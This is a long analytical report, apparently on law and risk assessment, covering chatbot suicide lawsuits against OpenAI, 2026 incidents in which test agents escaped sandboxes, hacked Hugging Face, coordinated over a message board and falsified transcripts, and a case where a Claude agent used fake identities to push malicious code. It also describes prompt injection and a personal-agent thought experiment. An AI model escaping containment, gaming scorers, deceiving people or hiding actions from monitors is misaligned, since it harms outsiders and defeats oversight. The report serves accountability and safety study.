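Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had first used ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive in San Francisco. They allege that over several months ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

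The parents of a vulnerable teenager allege that ChatGPT's design was defective because its memory, simulated empathy and constant agreement kept him talking. They describe alternative designs that would check ages, give parents controls and end conversations about methods of suicide. They argue that ending such conversations was feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. This argument closely fits the American test for design defects, since the company would only have to apply an existing technique to another danger.

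OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. His history is relevant to causation. The terms are a weaker defense, since OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore them.

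OpenAI has faced many similar suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on the same day in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes relatives in a San Francisco courtroom who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

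### How many users are at risk

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health problems. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that its figures might change as its methods improved, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

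These figures measure exposure, not how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that its models handled badly, so the remaining 9% should not be applied to the 1.2 million people.

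Since then, OpenAI has continued to publish such scores for new models, including GPT-6 Astra. These scores measure how a model responds, while the October figures estimated how many people need a good response. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If several companies reported in the same format, outsiders could compare them, though a high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the company's system for detecting distress is sensitive.

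### Why the capability thresholds missed these harms

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its Preparedness Framework covered cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated the model low on three of these and medium on persuasion, which still allowed release. The persuasion tests measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, but not whether a lonely teenager would come to depend on it.

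OpenAI had noticed the danger. The system card it published that August discusses emotional reliance and quotes a tester telling the model that this was their last day together. But the company treated emotional reliance as a subject for further study, and no threshold applied to it.

The 2025 framework's threshold for severe harm would also have missed deaths that happen one at a time, in different homes, and with several causes each, because nobody is likely to add them up. Character Technologies had no frontier safety framework.

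Even a lower severity threshold would not have been enough, because the problem was mostly what the models tended to do rather than what they could do. They could recite a crisis line's number, and by OpenAI's account ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to get help. On the day his parents sued, the company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An evaluator who asked a single question about suicide might have seen a perfect answer. To find the failure, an evaluator had to think of a distressed teenager who talks to the model for hours every night, and test conversations like those.

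### What the companies changed

Character Technologies announced more safety measures when Garcia sued in October 2024, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025 it stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update.

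The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but there was other pressure too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, and parents testified in the Senate.

A later improvement to a product can look like an admission that a safer design was possible from the start. US federal courts generally don't let victims use later repairs to prove that a product was defective, because companies might hesitate to make repairs if they did. California courts allow it in strict liability cases. Under the EU Directive, a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

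### Proof, delay and the limits of product law

Causation will often be hard to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and American courts have traditionally treated it as the victim's own act, which can break the causal link to anyone else's conduct. Given the baseline of 72,000 deaths, companies can also expect many users to die by suicide whatever the chatbot's design. But courts in chatbot cases can read months of messages between the user and the system, a much fuller record than exists for most conversations between people. A transcript still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Comparing rates of self-harm among similar users before and after a design change would help answer that question, and the companies hold most of the data.

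Courts are also slow. Fifteen months passed between Sewell's death and the ruling that his mother's case could go ahead, and another six before the company barred minors from open-ended conversations. Any remedy came too late for the families. Later users may still benefit, because a company can change its product as soon as it sees a lawsuit coming. Liability can therefore prevent some harm, but only after enough people have been hurt for someone to notice the pattern. Safety regulators can act before then if they know what to look for.

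Whether chatbots are products is less settled in the United States than in the EU. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and her line between design and expression will be hard to apply. Verifying ages is clearly a matter of design, but a character's claim to be a real person is expression that may also result from how the company built the character. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider trend in which courts examine the design of digital services, starting with social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Families can also fall back on negligence claims, which require proof of carelessness but do not depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

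A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets sells a system that has a 2% chance each year of doing $10 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. It would reduce expected damage to society by $100 million a year (0.01 × $10 billion), twice what it costs. But the company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected costs by only $10 million a year (0.01 × $1 billion). A company that cared only about its own costs would not buy it.

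The EU Directive forbids legal caps on damages, but victims still can't collect money that a bankrupt company doesn't have. The Directive lets them claim the full amount from either the manufacturer or the maker of a defective component, which helps if only one of them can pay. It also allows member states to compensate victims from a fund when the liable company is insolvent. A fund gives companies no more reason to be careful, unless riskier companies have to contribute more. Compulsory insurance could both compensate victims and encourage care, since an insurer has reason to inspect a company and charge more for a dangerous design. OpenAI or Google could easily pay damages for individual deaths, so the limit on what a company can pay matters little in the chatbot suits, but it would leave most victims of a catastrophe without compensation.

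## The July 2026 incidents in which agents acted against outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for their capabilities broke into one company's servers and, in a separate incident, tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The victims had not built, bought or used the agents. Product liability law mostly deals with things that a company has sold, but OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the break-in.

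### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

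The research model that did most of the damage was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part, running with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint study with the nonprofit Redwood Research. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded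 four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have led to the incidents. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check both the flag and how they got it.

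METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that they hoped to find records of other test runs there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, but agrees that many continued after they had their flags. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

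Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's servers until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused and left.

The study has limits. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so many and so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential details, though METR stated that, apart from what the study notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The study did not cover OpenAI's response to the attack, so the public account of how the company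 found out about it comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Who was affected and how OpenAI found out

| Affected party | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Took control of servers, copied private code and collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging |
| Hugging Face's users | Used 14 login tokens that were exposed online, and copied some private datasets |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Took over the customer's application and used it to launch further attacks |
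| A user of a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Used the account to store stolen credentials and attack tools |
| OpenAI itself | Gained administrator access to a group of research computers |

Modal confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On May 26, agents in a different project used exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team decided the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and testing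 resumed two days later. The response leaders had not understood that the agents were working together.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about strange activity on its network. Its staff traced this to ExploitGym, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI announced its role the following day. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

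Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI's delay mattered because Hugging Face had to respond without knowing the attackers' goal, while OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they did not have to escape. It also turned off the developers' filters. The agents' task was to find protected data in a simulated network, and nobody told them to leave real people alone.

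AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the task. Claude Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3%).

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. It left notes offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

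A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only on an isolated system. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several attempts had come close to working. An assessor who starts with affected parties would still count the maintainer's lost time, and would consider the damage to open-source projects if maintainers can no longer trust contributions from strangers.

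AISI accepted some of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### The replay

To test whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation, AISI's researchers recreated the scenario with simulated targets and varied what they told the model. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. Models from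 other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

The replay can't fully settle what the model believed was real, because its targets were simulated. A model that ignored the researchers' statement reached the right conclusion, even if its stated reasons were bad. But a maintainer who approves malicious code is harmed whatever the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

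Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often described it as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of testing. Better training should make outsiders safer when people use the models for real work, but outsiders may be no safer if the models behaved better because they recognized a test. Researchers could make the scenario harder to recognize as a test and see whether attacks become more common again.

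Anthropic's first public response, in August, was a cautious call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's. By then it was harsher about its model, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

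Anthropic had also found four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe. These four incidents are weaker evidence of bad propensities than AISI's, because the testers had given Claude false information about its environment, but the effect on the owners of the systems it entered was the same.

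### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, which in California is a harm or obstruction that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The other forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI sold the model that did the damage.

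The state alleges that:

- the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight;
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources;
- it broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it tested its models;
- its agents carried out similar attacks on databases of code used by many applications, on informational websites, and on foreign government databases of sensitive health information;
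- it admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Foreseeability is the best supported by public evidence, since OpenAI's timeline includes the warnings in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion from that timeline in August. OpenAI's technical report instead attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which a court could accept if each warning looked minor at the time.

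The figure of 80 is harder to interpret because "losing control" could mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page or that it broke into a hospital. California complains that OpenAI gave it only high-level descriptions of selected incidents and refused to provide details of the rest. If so, the state may not know how serious most of the incidents were.

The state also claims that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert on July 19 started the investigation and that its staff then approached Hugging Face with the evidence. Emails between the companies should show which account is right. Similarly, only internal documents can settle the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies.

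OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He added that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, as reported in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support the second point, but it is a weak defense because a company can more easily foresee a danger that the whole industry knows about.

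A nuisance claim is also difficult because the agents harmed a handful of organizations, and a court may doubt that this counts as harming a considerable number of people. California responds that a future incident could reach anyone who relies on a computer or the internet. Even if the state wins, the remedies named in the complaint's title are mostly orders and penalties, so Hugging Face might receive nothing.

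### Cyber thresholds and internal tests

OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking. It blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests in its public products, and it ran ExploitGym to measure what the models could do without those blocks. But its framework called for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, which OpenAI had not yet assigned to any model. A High rating for either model would therefore not have required OpenAI to protect outsiders during the test.

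The test lacked several protections that OpenAI gives its customers, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later tried ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold, although the model was just as capable as before. OpenAI also found that its monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

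Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so no cyber rating under it could have triggered safeguards for AISI's test. The framework also binds only Anthropic, and AISI chose the test's settings.

Testing for dangerous abilities can endanger outsiders, because evaluators remove safeguards and run the test many times. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outsider, a company that runs 20,000 agents should expect 20 attacks. If better safeguards make an attack 100 times less likely, it should expect 0.2, which still leaves about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99999^20,000). The 18% figure assumes that agents act independently, but at OpenAI hundreds of agents joined an attack that a few had started. The average rate would therefore have understated the danger of a very large incident.

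### The AI Act before release

European law would have added little, even if it applied to tests run by an American company or a British agency. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into use. This exclusion fits OpenAI's research model. It fits Sol less well because Sol was already on the market, and the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models may be relevant.

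The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the rules. OpenAI was running a laboratory test, and it did not become real-world testing when the agents reached the internet. AISI's test was closer to real-world testing because it deliberately included the live internet, but the challenge itself took place on a simulated network.

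Even without the exclusion, the Act would not have required a rights assessment, because Annex III does not list hacking tests as a high-risk use. The Act's method of identifying affected groups could have suited the problem, but lawmakers applied it to organizations that make decisions about people whose names they know.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face has a weak claim under the EU's new product liability rules, which compensate individuals, not companies. The research model also never reached the market. American product liability law similarly applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute a product. OpenAI did sell Sol, but the version it sold had safeguards that were removed for the test, so Hugging Face would struggle to show that this version was defective.

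Negligence fits better, because it concerns careless conduct and does not require a sale. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the warnings in June and July. It might still struggle to recover purely financial losses, such as staff time spent rebuilding servers, because courts often limit such claims between strangers. Laws against computer intrusion usually require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes important gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

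The software maintainer has even less to claim damages for, because the agent injured nobody, destroyed nothing of the maintainer's, and failed to get its code accepted. A lawsuit makes sense for outsiders like the maintainer only after an attack succeeds.

### Was release the common weakness?

Capability thresholds and the laws that protect affected people both failed at the same stage, before release. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release, the AI Act excludes earlier research, and product law generally applies only after a sale. All three are based on the assumption that a product cannot hurt the public until a company provides it to someone. That was reasonable when a model could only answer its testers' questions, but an agent that can reach the internet can hurt outsiders while it is still being tested.

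But timing explains only part of the failure. The UN's Guiding Principles cover everything a company does, so human rights impact assessments do not depend on a product's release. Under the principles, OpenAI should have considered who its tests could harm and repaired any harm to people's rights, such as the privacy of users whose data its agents copied. But nothing forced OpenAI to do a human rights assessment. The AI Act's rights assessment would probably have missed the incidents at any stage, because it applies only to a list of uses.

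OpenAI also had safeguards during testing, including sandboxes, security alerts and a team to respond to the alerts. The agents got past the sandboxes, and staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue or resume. A rule covering internal tests would have helped only if it also made someone responsible for stopping them.

A list of affected parties might have changed those decisions. Suppose an assessor had written one on July 6, before testing resumed, using the records from May and June. It could have looked like this:

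| Outsider | Why they might be at risk | What OpenAI could do first |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and its users | Agents had already used exposed tokens there | Warn the company and agree on an emergency contact |
| The creators of ExploitGym and similar tests | They may hold answers or details of the scoring | Ask which services store them |
| Owners of other online accounts and services | Agents with internet access could use them to reach a target | Block internet access, and stop the test if an agent gets through |

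This list is much easier to write now than it was then. The records were scattered among teams, and an assessor who had never seen agents cooperate might have written only "anyone with a computer online". Even that vague entry would have been a reason to ask what would happen if the sandbox failed. The assessor would also have needed capability results, because a company that believes its model can't escape the sandbox has no reason to plan for the people outside it.

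AISI could have drawn up the list of affected parties from the test's settings alone. An agent with open internet access, a hacking task and no instruction to avoid strangers can reach the maintainers of any public project. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### Changes after the incidents

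OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped all training and use of it by July 25. It now separates risky tests from the internet with two independent layers of controls. It monitors the reasoning of every model at Sol's level or above during training and tests that involve tools. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also begun rewarding models for recognizing an impossible task and stopping, and is building training exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

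Monitoring depends on accurate records, and agents had tried to falsify theirs. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found small falsified passages that showed a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its own graders and monitors read. METR did not check this claim, so an outside test of the monitors would be useful. The falsified passages seem to have been meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but they could also mislead anyone who relied on those transcripts.

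AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time, and checks to confirm that every task has a legitimate solution. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. At the end of August, Anthropic described its own response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

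Most of these measures make an attack less likely or easier to stop, but they do less for an outsider whom an agent has already harmed. OpenAI's new incident response plan specifies who decides on notifying affected parties, but only "where appropriate", and OpenAI judges when notification is appropriate.

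## One personal agent assessed under each method

The agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 were working on hacking tasks with few safeguards. A personal agent runs ordinary errands with its safeguards on, but it also deals with people who never chose to use it.

Before Dots, OpenAI had built a product with most of what such an agent needs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to a customer's other accounts, such as Google Drive. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* also lists email and calendars.

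Suppose Nina, who runs a small café, has an agent that can read her inbox and files, send email in her name, pay with her card and browse the web. She tells it to book a restaurant for her father's 70th birthday, invite 60 relatives and friends, and spend no more than $3,000. The harms below are invented.

| Affected party | How the agent reaches them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nina, the account holder | Her card and inbox | It pays a $1,500 deposit for the wrong date |
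| The guests, who receive its email | Her address book | It shows all 60 addresses to everyone, including a guest's violent former husband |
| Restaurants | Their booking pages | It reserves a room at four restaurants and cancels three on the day |
| Her father, whose data it reads | Old emails about his health | It mentions his dementia in the invitation, and forgets to tell the restaurant about his nut allergy |
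| The owner of a booking website | Its browser | It reloads the site so often that other customers can't get through |

Everyone on this list except Nina is an outsider.

### The four assessments

| Method | Question for the assessor | Evidence needed | Harm caught | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe? | Tests of skill in areas such as biology and hacking | A customer gets help with a weapon | Everything that goes wrong with the party |
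| EU AI Act | Is this use banned or high-risk? | The system's intended purpose and the provider's documents | Unfair treatment in a listed use, such as hiring | Everything that goes wrong with the party |
| Human rights impact assessment | Whose rights could the agent harm, and how severely? | Facts about the product and interviews with people at risk | The exposed address, the leaked diagnosis, the allergic reaction | The restaurants' lost income, and failures that nobody thinks to raise |
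| Product safety and liability law | Is the product as safe as people may expect? | Proof of a defect, an injury and a link between them | The allergic reaction | The lost deposit, the restaurants' lost income and, usually, the leaked diagnosis |

OpenAI has put consumer agents through the first of these assessments. The *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an agent that used a browser on customers' behalf. OpenAI gave it the same ratings as GPT-4o, low in three areas and medium for persuasion. The card separately lists the risks of harmful tasks, mistakes by the model, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that an agent follows as if they came from its user. These risks are much more relevant to the birthday party than the ratings are.

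OpenAI acted on that list too. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it had the agent ask for confirmation before completing a transaction and required customers to supervise it on email sites. A monitor checked the screen and paused the agent if something looked suspicious. But there is no threshold for how many private messages an agent may send to the wrong people before OpenAI has to withdraw it.

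The difference was even clearer with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI applied its High threshold for biological weapons to a product that Sherwood News introduced as a way to buy tuxedos and book hotels. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before making purchases and, for the time being, to refuse banking tasks. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists the Preparedness Framework as the product's safety framework, although the permission requests probably protect most customers more.

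Confirmations mainly protect the account holder. Nina will probably notice the wrong date if the agent shows it to her before paying. But she may well approve an invitation that reveals every guest's address, because she doesn't know that one guest is hiding from someone.

Few of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to the party. A general assistant has no intended purpose on the Act's high-risk list, so its provider does not have to manage risks under Article 9. Nina has no duties either, because the Act does not count a person who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer. The Act's transparency rules may help the guests a little. A provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious, but it is unclear whether an email sent in Nina's name counts as direct interaction. *Introducing the ARC Framework*, from Singapore's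 government technology agency, GovTech, credits the Act with useful principles but finds that it lacks a specific focus on agents.

A human rights assessor would do better by interviewing the staff of a women's shelter, who could explain why a visible email address may be dangerous. The assessor would put that harm near the top of the list even though it threatens only one guest in 60. An evaluator could measure how often the agent reveals guests' addresses by having it send 1,000 practice invitations to fake addresses, but would be unlikely to think of that test without the interview.

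Product liability law helps Nina's father if he eats a nut and ends up in the hospital, because the EU's new Directive also protects people who never used the product. The agent's logs might show that it had read about his allergy in an old email and left it out of the booking. He would still have to establish that this made the product defective, and the manufacturer could argue that he should have mentioned the allergy himself. The Directive does not cover Nina's lost deposit because it is a purely financial loss.

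None of the four methods deals with the late cancellations or the overloaded website. Restaurants can protect themselves by charging a cancellation fee, and a website can block visitors who reload it too often. But a restaurant that starts to demand deposits because of agents will also demand them from customers who book by phone.

### A purpose that changes from day to day

On Monday, Nina asks the same agent to sort 40 applications for a waiter's job and pick the best five. She is now using the agent for work, and filtering job applications is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Once the high-risk rules apply, this request could give her a provider's obligations, as could happen to a bank that uses a chatbot to score loans. The software is the same as it was on Saturday, and Nina is unlikely to know that her legal position has changed.

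Companies that give agents fixed jobs can avoid this problem. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos assessed an agent that handles its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the work. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the problem and proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

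The first two questions resemble the human rights tests of scale and irremediability. Dayos could answer them before launch because it knew every type of request its staff would make. The developer of Nina's agent doesn't know this in advance. It could have software sort each request as it arrives and stop the agent when it recognizes a hiring decision, but the software might not be able to tell whether "pick the five best people from these emails" refers to waiters or to guests for a pub quiz.

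Who is affected also depends on what the agent does. Nina never named the four restaurants, and she doesn't know who runs the booking site. An assessor who wanted to consult the restaurants or the site's operator before she gave the order could not have found them. Privacy International notes that OpenAI ultimately leaves users to weigh the trade-offs when they decide what information to provide. This makes sense for Nina's own secrets, but her inbox also contains her father's diagnosis, and he had no part in the decision.

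Strangers can also manipulate the agent through prompt injections. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of this danger for agents with unsupervised access to email. The list of affected parties therefore depends partly on who writes to Nina.

The hardest effects to assess come from many agents acting at once. Suppose a city's restaurants have 10,000 tables on a Saturday night, and 3,000 customers each send an agent to book one. To be safe, every agent tries to reserve four tables and plans to cancel three at the last minute. The agents would try to book 12,000 tables, so every table would be booked, but 7,000 would stay empty if nobody could fill them in time. Each agent acted sensibly, and an assessment of any one of them would find only a minor nuisance.

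IMDA gives a related example in which competing companies use agents to set prices. The agents watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to cooperate. Researchers have studied this behavior in simpler pricing software and are now studying it in agents built on language models. Testing for it is difficult because no single company can control or inspect all the agents involved.

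### The same model with different permissions

Capability tests have the opposite weakness. They measure the model, but much of the danger depends on what people connect it to. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it can decide how to reach a goal). An agent that can only read a database can't damage it, while one that can operate a whole computer can do almost anything a person could do there.

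IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make a mistake more likely, such as complex tasks. Access to outside systems is in both groups, because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, and an attacker can use them to reach the agent. IMDA contrasts scheduling a meeting, which the agent can easily move, with emailing someone outside the organization, which is hard to undo.

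A rough calculation shows how much the setup matters. Suppose customers give an agent 100,000 tasks like Nina's each year, and in 2% of them it writes an email that reveals private information.

| Setup | Private details sent out per year |
|---|---|
| It can look for restaurants but has no access to email | 0 |
| It drafts emails, and customers catch three-quarters of the mistakes | 500 |
| It drafts emails, but customers only skim them and catch a tenth | 1,800 |
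| It sends emails without asking | 2,000 |

The model would get the same score on a capability test in every row. The risk in the third row is realistic because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, which is called automation bias. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond to its requests, since a customer who approves every email within a second is probably not reading them.

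Customers can also change the setup after testing. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million. Most will pose no special danger, so an evaluator doesn't need to test them all. But the evaluator should at least test the agent with private files, untrusted web pages and outgoing email together, because a prompt injection could make it email the files to a stranger.

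Propensity also varies with the setup, as OpenAI found when it reran its hacking test with the instructions and software from its public products. A propensity score from one setup may therefore be of little use for predicting behavior in another.

Capability tests are still useful for personal agents. A model with a browser is more dangerous if it can break into the websites it visits, and its developer needs to know whether it can. According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Google DeepMind team's article in *Nature* proposes profiling agents by autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality, which gives more detail than a single risk level. These profiles distinguish a system that places pieces on a simulated game board from one that can make payments, although people may call both agents. But the four dimensions describe the agent, so an assessor would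 still have to work out who receives its payments.

### A wiped computer

An ordinary user can lose control of where an agent acts. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave an example at the 2026 China National Computer Congress. One of his students told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data on the machine was lost (李, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, *China Youth Daily*).

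The student's teacher gave this short account without naming the product or explaining how the agent got out of the sandbox, so the cause may have been a badly configured sandbox as much as the agent's own choice. The victim was the user, not an outsider. If the computer had stored research interviews, the people interviewed could have lost something too, and they might never have found out why.

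The four methods would have done little for the student. One wiped computer is far below any company's threshold for severe harm, and reproducing a software flaw is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The EU's liability rules exclude data used for work, which might include the student's. A human rights assessor might have warned about lost data, but would probably have put more serious harms first.

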